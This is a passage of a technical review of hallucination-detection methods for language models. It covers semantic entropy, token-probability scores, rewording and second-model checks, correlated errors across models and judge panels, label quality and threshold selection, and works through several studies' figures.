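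The bound also implies that at most about 75% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers on AmbigQA and HotpotQA had zero entropy, since its AUROC on those datasets was 0.62. On the handwritten cheques, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, the value that results when every question has only one group.

The size of $c$ also depends on how the program groups the answers. Pawar and colleagues chose a separate embedding-similarity threshold for each dataset: 0.95 for AmbigQA, 0.90 for the financial summaries and 0.80 for SQuAD. A stricter threshold puts more answers in separate groups, which may partly explain AmbigQA's low share. Two summaries of the same text can easily have a similarity above 0.90 even if they give different figures, and the program then counts them as agreeing.

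A wrong answer whose samples all fall into one group is not always a repeated error. For GPT-5.4, the graded similarity score did much better than standard semantic entropy on the financial summaries. The samples evidently differed in informative ways that grouping discarded. For GPT-4.1 mini, however, the graded score was no better than guessing on the same dataset. Changing the threshold didn't help either. Pawar and colleagues tried five values from 0.80 to 0.98, and the best of their four entropy scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.51.

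Raising the temperature increased the number of groups only modestly. On HotpotQA, the share of all questions with one group fell from 89% to 79%, so most questions still produced no disagreement.

### Errors that follow other errors

A model generates each token from the text before it, so one false statement in a long answer can lead to another. If a model wrongly writes in a biography that Valsted's lighthouse opened in 1931, it may later describe a tenth anniversary in 1941. The second date is also false, but it follows from the first, so the model may have little uncertainty about it.

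*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested this on long answers from four Qwen3 models. Claude searched the web to label each claim as supported or unsupported. The table compares the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in an answer with that of the consecutive unsupported claims right after it.

| Model size (parameters) | Entropy, first | Entropy, following | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
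|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the following claims, which were nearly four times as common overall. The ratio fell from 6.0 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the largest.

Chakrabarti also found that errors tend to cluster. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the largest of the four models made an unsupported claim 50% of the time after another unsupported one, but 29% after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Some of this clustering may occur because certain parts of a topic are harder than others, but changing the models' token choices after an error did reduce later errors.

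The lower entropy doesn't prove that detection gets worse. A detector must separate false claims from true ones, and the comparison covers only false ones. If true claims also have lower entropy later in an answer, a detector could separate the two just as well. Chakrabarti gives no AUROC for the two groups and doesn't compare detectors directly. In addition, no human checked Claude's labels in the study.

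Whether a metric detects a repeated error should depend partly on how it draws its samples. If a program regenerates a sentence from the text before it, the new versions inherit any error in that text. SelfCheckGPT starts every sample from the original prompt, so a sample may avoid that error and the ones that depend on it. Starting from the prompt won't help detect claim C, because the model produces that claim from the prompt each time.

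### Are most errors confabulations?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that pairwise metrics can still catch most mistakes if repeated errors are rare. They note that semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on the model's internal state, even though such a classifier can also detect consistent errors. They take this as a sign that confabulations are a main category of error, which they expect to remain common as models improve.

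Their results support the first part for the models they tested. By the reversed bound, an average AUROC of 0.790 means that at most 42% of the wrong answers had zero entropy, so at least 58% showed some variation over ten samples, though some of that variation may have been harmless.

But the test by Farquhar and colleagues favored confabulations. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers left these out to make the questions harder and induce confabulations. With the passages, the models made too few errors to study. The comparison with the trained classifier is also less convincing now. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a newer classifier did about as well as semantic entropy on errors that varied from sample to sample and far better on errors that didn't.

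Tan and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how the balance between repeated and varying errors changes with model size. They counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total.

A small calculation shows what this does to a detector. The AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. With the averages for semantic entropy from Tan and colleagues, and a share $c$ of repeated errors,

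$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.46\,c + 0.88\,(1-c)$$

| Share of repeated errors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.54 |

A detector can thus go from good to nearly useless without getting worse at detecting either kind of error, if the model stops making the mistakes that the detector was good at finding. This shift, along with the cruder grouping method in the newer test, may partly explain why semantic entropy did so much worse on GPT-5.4 than on LLaMA 2.

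The claim that confabulations are a large share of errors therefore holds only for some tasks. The samples fell into more than one group for 61% of GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers on AmbigQA, but for only 1% on the financial summaries. The evidence on model size stops at 72 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues in the strongest current models.

### What token probabilities add

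Token probabilities can distinguish between answers that look equally stable across samples. An answer with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.999 can both easily appear in ten samples out of ten. Counting samples then gives them the same score, even though the first is less certain.

Pawar and colleagues' TopK score uses this information. At each position in a response, the program takes the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy. If the two best candidates for a digit have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If they have 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. With $H_i$ as the average entropy over the tokens of response $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ as the average log-probability of the tokens the model actually chose, the score for $N$ responses is

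$$U = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \text{Var}(\bar{\ell}_1, \dots, \bar{\ell}_N)$$

The second term measures how much the model's confidence varies between responses. The score needs no labeled answers, except to choose a threshold.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 mini | TopK, GPT-4.1 mini | TopK, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.630 |
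| Financial summaries | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.812 |

TopK helped most where a single wrong date, amount or digit makes an answer false. Such an error barely changes an embedding, but the model may have given another digit nearly the same probability. On AmbigQA, where the samples already disagreed fairly often, TopK added almost nothing.

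The results are not very stable. When Pawar and colleagues generated new answers with GPT-4.1 mini, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, so wrong summaries tended to look more certain than right ones. The GPT-5.4 results also use less information, because that model's interface returned a probability only for the chosen token. The entropy term was therefore always zero, leaving only the variation in confidence.

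CoCoA, which Pawar and colleagues also tested, combines the two kinds of signal by multiplying a response's token uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. If the samples are nearly identical, the product is close to zero however uncertain the tokens are, so CoCoA can miss repeated errors for the same reason as semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues' "gated" method avoids this by using token probabilities alone when all the samples fall into one group. Their "stacked" method feeds both signals into one classifier. It had the best or tied-for-best AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. The gated and stacked methods both need labeled answers from the same task, which someone without reference answers may not be able to get.

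Token probabilities can't detect an error that the model makes with high confidence. Among wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group, between 21% and 56%, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK score than the median right answer. An uninformative score would give 50%. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, token probability had an average AUROC of only 0.56 on repeated errors. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 both to 1931 as the year Valsted's lighthouse opened and to Aarhus as her birthplace, there is no reason in the samples or the probabilities to doubt the date.

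## Comparing answers from different models or prompts

Samples from one model with one prompt can all contain the same mistake, like the false opening date in the Valsted biography. A program can try to expose such a mistake by rewording the question, in case the mistake depends on the wording, or by asking a second model, which may not make it. The program then compares the answers much as before.

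### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares answers from different models and to different wordings of a question. In its example, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered no each time it was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", although it gave 7 and 13 as divisors in one sample and 7 and 19 in another. The same model correctly answered yes when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691.

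In SAC3, a language model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a second prompt filters out any that change the meaning. The tested model answers each rewording once. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

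Rewording gave an AUROC of 0.813 on questions from HotpotQA, compared with 0.742 for ordinary resampling, and 0.772 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.705. Using more than about five rewordings added little. For 500 questions about prime numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.994, but that test was easy because the right answer was always yes and the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model that called every number prime once the question changed would have got a perfect score.

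Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, charted the same data in eight styles and asked three vision-language models the same question about each chart. Agreement across the eight charts predicted correct answers better than agreement across eight samples for a single chart, with an AUROC about 0.10 higher. Much of the disagreement came from switching the plotting software, while most other style changes had no measurable effect. So the kind of rewording may matter more than the number of rewordings.

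Rewording probably won't help, however, if the model has learned a falsehood, such as an opening date from a mistaken web page.

### Adding a second model

SAC3 can also send the questions to a second model, called the verifier. With the open model Guanaco 33B as verifier, the AUROC rose to 0.880 on HotpotQA, but on Natural Questions it was 0.727, below the result for rewording alone. On a set of wrong answers about US senators, both verifiers that Zhang and colleagues tried refused many of the questions. Rewording alone caught 97% of these wrong answers, and adding Guanaco's answers lowered this to 86%. A refusal is not evidence for or against an answer, so a program should handle it separately.

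Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, studied how much a second model can add. They first estimated the best result possible from one model's samples. For each question, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and used an NLI model to score entailment between every pair. Semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and average disagreement each turn these scores into one number. Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network on labeled examples to find the best way to combine them. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing method came very close to the network's AUROC, so new formulas for the same scores probably won't help much.

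This ceiling is only an estimate, since a better network might extract more from the table. It also depends on the comparator.

Xue and colleagues then drew ten samples from a second model and built another table, which compares the first model's samples with the second model's. Let $D_{\text{self}}$ be 1 minus the average entailment in the first table and $D_{\text{cross}}$ be 1 minus the average in the second. The combined score is

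$$s = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second model. The second table raised the estimated ceiling, and this weighted sum came close to the new ceiling when they chose $\lambda$ well.

Suppose the first model dates Valsted's lighthouse to 1931 in all ten samples, while the second gives 1934 in eight samples and 1931 in two. With a perfect comparator, $D_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.8, so the score is 0.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. If both models always give Aarhus as the birthplace, that claim scores 0. Samples from the first model alone couldn't distinguish the two claims, because they agree with each other on both.

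If the second model were always right, $1 - D_{\text{cross}}$ would be the probability that a sample from the first model is correct. Real models make mistakes, but a second model can improve detection even when it is weaker than the first, as weaker verifiers did for Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA.

### When to call the second model

To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the second model only for doubtful cases:

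1. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is below a threshold $t_1$, accept the answer.
2. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is above a higher threshold $t^*$, flag it.
3. Otherwise, sample the second model and flag the answer if $D_{\text{cross}}$ is at least $t_2$.

They chose the thresholds with 400 labeled answers. The table gives average results with Llama 3 70B as the second model.

| Dataset | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions sent to the second model for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
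|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping nearly all of the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. The extra compute, relative to sampling the first model alone, is about $pN_v/N_t$, where $p$ is the share of questions sent to the second model and $N_v$ and $N_t$ are the sizes of the second and first models. If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, sending on 72% of the questions adds more than seven times the original compute. With that much compute available, it might be better to have the larger model answer the questions. If the sizes are reversed, the second model adds at most a tenth of the original compute.

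A more serious weakness of the rule is that Step 1 accepts consistent answers without further checks, so it would accept the false opening date, which has a $D_{\text{self}}$ of 0.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They drew two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instead of ten answers from one model. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples agreed most, wrong answers differed from the other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. This difference shrank as a model's own samples became less consistent. A second model is thus most informative in the cases that step 1 is likely to skip. Setting $t_1$ to 0 would send those cases to the second model too, but it would save fewer calls.

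Another check takes less compute. It runs the second model over the first model's answer and measures how low a probability it assigns to the words. This takes one pass over the text and generates nothing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes this method but doesn't claim that it always beats comparing samples.

### When two models make the same mistake

Two models may share training data, and with it the same false beliefs. If each model is wrong on a share $p$ of questions and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

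$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. Both are wrong on 4% if their errors are independent, and on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% if the correlation is 0.5. Some of these shared errors are still detectable because the models give different wrong answers, such as 1931 and 1929 for the date of the lighthouse. The comparison misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. In the table, this is assumed to happen in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

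| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Exactly one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Share of the first model's errors that escape | 12% | 36% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 9.1% |

Even when the two models' errors are correlated, comparing their answers reveals 64% of the first model's mistakes, including ones that the first model repeats in every sample. Correlation also halves the false alarms, because the second model's answer differs less often from a correct first answer. But an answer on which both models agree is wrong two and a half times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

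The 60% in this example comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard the average was 60%, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

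Later figures are as high or higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 15 questions.

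Some of these shared errors are probably faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These studies also used multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, whereas two models that each invent a date can differ in many more ways.

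### Panels that answer the question

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem independently: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The models never saw each other's answers. Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors. For $M$ models with average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, it is

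$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the same wrong answer that the other models tend to give. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. For two models with an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, $k$ is 1 and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the same as before. Adding a third model lowers this only to 8.8%, and adding a fourth lowers it to 7.0%. If the errors were independent, all four models would be wrong on 0.16% of questions.

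| Benchmark | Whole panel gives the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The 3.0% for GPQA is a share of all 198 questions, so it understates how often unanimous answers were wrong. Together, the two GPQA figures imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 questions and wrong on 6 of them, or nearly one in four. In the cases that Liu inspected, the models had all applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

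Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its ten answer options, on the grounds that they force wrong answers to coincide. More options should make wrong answers coincide less often, since two random wrong choices match one time in nine with ten options but one time in three with GPQA's four. Shared misconceptions or faulty questions are more plausible causes. The set-up may also have contributed, because the panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 63% of 48 GPQA questions right in Ding's test.

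The panel still did better than repeated samples from one of its members. On AIME 2024, four answers from four models gave the right result for 70% of the problems (21), compared with 43% (13) for 32 samples from Qwen3-235B. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between families. Most of the reduction therefore came from using a different model, even one from the same family.

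The method also worked for code. Liu counted programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on the same inputs. Programs from unanimous panels passed the held-out tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the panel split.

### Panels that judge an answer

A panel can instead vote on whether a finished answer is right. Unlike panels that write their own answers, two judges who can only vote "right" or "wrong" always agree when both are mistaken, so comparing their votes can't reveal the errors they share.

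Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that chose the better of two responses. To express how much independent evidence $n$ judges provide, they use

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. On this dataset, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles, so varying the prompt did little to make the votes independent.

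The next table compares panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

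Using judges from different providers didn't make their errors independent. Across the six stronger models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between strong and small models, at 0.07.

A panel of highly correlated judges can still be good if each judge makes few errors. By the formula for two models, judges with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on 4.8% of pairs, about seven times as often as independent judges with the same error rate. The small models, with a 34% error rate and a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on 16%. The stronger judges are both wrong far less often, even though they are less independent. The mixed panel had the most independent evidence but still lost to the three strongest judges from different providers.

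Wrong labels may also inflate the correlation between strong judges. If 3% of the pairs were mislabeled and every judge chose correctly on them, those pairs would count as shared errors and make up more than half of the 4.8%. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten small-model judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would hardly matter. Choosing the better response is a different task from checking facts, so the exact figures may not apply to hallucination detection.

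### How much agreement is enough

Khanbayov and Kurban derive a condition under which agreement proves that the most common answer is right. Suppose no single wrong answer to a question makes up more than $1/L$ of the wrong answers. If the most common answer is wrong, its share of all answers can't exceed $1/L$ either. Agreement above $1/L$ therefore guarantees that the most common answer is right.

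If the wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, $L$ is 2 and agreement above 50% is enough. If every wrong answer is the same, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement is enough. The condition fails for the GPQA questions on which Liu's whole panel gave the same wrong answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban estimated a median $L$ of 1.33 to 1.50 for their chart-reading models on questions where the most common answer was wrong, which corresponds to thresholds between 67% and 75%. But $L$ is below the median for up to half of these questions, so a threshold based on the median can't guarantee a right answer. Measuring $L$ also requires knowing the correct answers, and a value from one set of questions may not hold for another. Khanbayov and Kurban tested individual models on redrawn charts, not panels of models, but the arithmetic is the same.

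Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on its own majority answers, its answers on new kinds of charts agreed with each other more, but the accuracy of its majority answers fell in all five runs, by 10 to 27 percentage points.

### Reconciling the results

The favorable and unfavorable studies mostly measure different things. Liu's panel beat repeated samples from one model, but Liu notes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is a good reason to answer questions with the best model instead of a vote, but the other models can still help find its errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one other model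 disagreed with the best model on most of the questions it got wrong. But flagging every answer on which any model disagreed would produce many false alarms.

For detecting errors that a model repeats across samples, the evidence favors adding a second model over drawing more samples from the first. Xue and colleagues found useful gains of 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC. Studies of shared errors give little reason to doubt this advantage, since even with a correlation of 0.5, only one model makes many of the errors. But they do show that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness on difficult factual questions, where several models can share the same misconception.

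Models are even less independent if they all read the same documents. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first without reports and then with identical reports compiled from a reference source. With the reports, the median share of models that chose the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%, and the average share that were right rose from 74% to 81%. More models agreed on a correct answer for 95 questions, and on a wrong answer for 11.

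## Choosing a metric and checking that it works

The choice of metric depends mainly on whether a trustworthy source document exists and whether the model that wrote the text is still available. The table covers five common situations; $N$ is the number of samples.

| Situation | What to use | What the score can establish | Extra generations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document comes with the task | Reference-based metric | Whether the document supports each claim | 0 | One per claim and passage |
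| A search turns up a trusted document | Reference-based metric | Whether the retrieved passages support each claim | 0 | The same, plus the searches |
| No document exists, but the model is available | Pairwise metric | Whether the model repeats each claim | $N$ | $N$ per claim |
| Only one stored output exists | Token probabilities, internal states or other models as judges | How confident the model was, or whether the judges accept the claim | 0 | None, or one verdict per judge and claim |
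| Many answers are acceptable | A list of correct answers, or a document | Whether the answer is on the list or has support | 0 | One per listed answer or passage |

In the first two situations, a reference-based metric is usually the better choice, since it was generally more accurate when researchers gave both kinds of metric the same comparator. In the third, disagreement between samples is a good reason to look for evidence. Agreement doesn't show that a claim is true, because models repeat some errors in every sample.

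### When only one output exists

A pairwise metric needs at least two outputs. If the original model and prompt are still available, the checker can draw new samples. Samples from a different model, or from a newer version of the same one, measure how stable that model's answers are, not the original model's.

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence from a single response. They use the answers of a larger "expert" model to learn how likely each of a smaller model's tokens is to match the expert's. They combine these estimates with the smaller model's token probabilities and entropies into 15 numbers per response, then train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the response is correct.

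This method needs no extra generations to check a response, but it requires the smaller model's internal states and a set of labeled responses. With an open model, a program can recompute the states by running the model over the stored prompt and answer. For a commercial model, the remaining options are usually to find a source document or ask other models to judge the text.

### When many answers are correct

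Pairwise metrics work best on questions with one correct answer. If a question has $n$ correct answers and a model gives each of them equally often, the semantic entropy is about $\ln n$. For four correct answers, the entropy is about 1.39, well above the 0.90 for the conflicting answers about where Valsted died.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with three versions of 539 questions. The first version has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out information the model needs, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

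The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models. This ratio measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a program rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering. The last column mixes clear questions with ambiguous ones.

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Clear and ambiguous questions |
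|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

When a question had several correct answers, harmless variation among the models' answers looked like uncertainty. The models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. They picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

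If the user knows how a question is ambiguous, the best solution is to rewrite it so that it has one answer. For other cases, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates how ambiguous each question is and an error predictor that uses this estimate. In one of the paper's examples, both 256 and 21 are valid answers, because the question could refer to all the levels of a game or only those before the difficulty stops rising. Error predictors that used the estimates often did as well as or better than those that used the true ambiguity labels.

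### Comparing the costs

The next table shows what it takes to check one biography with 20 claims.

| Method | New text | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Source document, five passages per claim | None | 100 |
| Ten samples, compared claim by claim | 10 biographies | 200 |
| Semantic entropy, six questions per claim | 120 questions and 360 short answers | 360 to 720 |

Once a good document is available, the reference-based check is the most informative of the three and takes the least work. Finding the document can add enough work that this check no longer takes the least, especially if a person has to do the search.

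Cherif tried to save money by choosing a method for each answer. A classifier estimated the risk of hallucination from features such as the complexity of the question and the length of the answer. Low-risk answers went to an NLI model, medium-risk answers to the all-pairs agreement score, and high-risk answers to self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims. The NLI model handled 40% of the answers, and its cost was counted as zero, so using self-evaluation for every answer would have cost about 1.7 times as much.

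The AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634, about what all-pairs agreement achieved alone. The procedure may do worse on new questions, because Cherif trained the classifier on results from the whole benchmark.

### Labeling a small set by hand

Published accuracy figures vary so much between models and tasks that anyone who plans to rely on a metric should test it on their own material. The first step is to take a random sample of the system's answers and have people mark each one as right or wrong.

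People who label answers need a clear criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this criterion matters. One person labeled 900 answers from three small models as factually correct or not. A second person independently labeled 300 of them, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then labeled the same answers under different instructions.

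When instructed to judge whether the short reference answer supported the whole response, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinated, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. Under a second instruction, which specified that a detail missing from the reference is an error only if it is false, GPT-5.4 marked 40 of the 147, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69 to 0.71, so a strong model may or may not interpret a vague instruction as intended.

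The first instruction measures faithfulness to the reference, which would be reasonable for a summary but not for an open question.

A model can label far more answers than a person can, but its labels first need checking against a hand-labeled set. A few hundred hand labels give only rough estimates of how well a metric works. Suppose a person labels 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are right. If a metric flags 20 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, its estimated recall is 50%, with a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points. Its estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, with a margin of about 5 points. Recall is less certain because it depends on only the 40 wrong answers.

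### How ROUGE labels inflated detectors' results

Many studies avoid hand labeling by using ROUGE-L to compare each answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L combines precision and recall into an F1 score, and studies commonly label an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3.

This rule penalizes long answers. Suppose the reference answer to "Where was Inga Valsted born?" is "Aarhus". The answer "Valsted was born in Aarhus" has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.33 and it counts as right. "Inga Valsted was born in Aarhus" has a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination.

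Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much such labels distort the evaluation of detectors. They generated answers with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets, then computed each detector's AUROC twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table gives results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches.

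| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, model-judge labels | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 76% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 32% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 55% |

Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, but they divided the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. The share of the advantage over guessing that was lost is a more useful measure here, since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

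ROUGE labels didn't inflate every score. For Llama, semantic entropy averaged 0.751 with ROUGE labels and 0.760 with the judge's labels. Perplexity also changed little, but EigenScore fell from 0.763 to 0.686.

Three people also labeled 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE and GPT-4o mini each detected 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as hallucinated really were, compared with about 74% for GPT-4o mini. Janiak and colleagues chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

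Bad labels don't always favor a detector. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $\alpha$ the share of answers labeled right that are actually wrong, and $\beta$ the share labeled wrong that are actually right. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, the definition of AUROC gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

With $A = 0.8$ and 10% errors in each group, the measured value is 0.74. Random errors therefore make every detector look worse by the same proportion, so the ranking of detectors doesn't change.

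Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the ranking of detectors can change when the correctness labels and a detector share a bias. Length is one such bias. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so they tend to look less certain. If ROUGE also marks longer answers as wrong, a detector scores higher because it measures length.

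### Comparing with answer length

Because of this problem, any test of a metric should include answer length as a baseline. Measuring length takes almost no computation. If a pairwise metric doesn't clearly beat this baseline on hand-labeled answers, the extra samples are probably a waste of money.

Evidence conflicts on how strong a baseline length is. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues with judge labels and example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with four models and four datasets, and found that length ranked last when a language model supplied the labels.

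One possible reason is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal with an explanation is usually longer than a one-word answer, so length may have detected refusals more than false statements. Anyone running a similar test should treat refusals separately.

### Choosing a threshold

The user has to decide how high a metric's score must be to flag an answer. A practical way is to set a tolerable false-alarm rate first. With 160 right answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold goes just below the 16th-highest score among them. Recall is the share of wrong answers that score above that threshold. A second labeled set gives a fairer estimate, because a threshold tends to look better on the answers used to choose it.

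A threshold on pairwise scores may not achieve the desired rate, because the scores can take few distinct values. With five samples and yes-or-no verdicts, the share of samples that lack a claim can take only six values. Semantic entropy has a similar limitation when most questions produce a single meaning group, because those questions all score zero.

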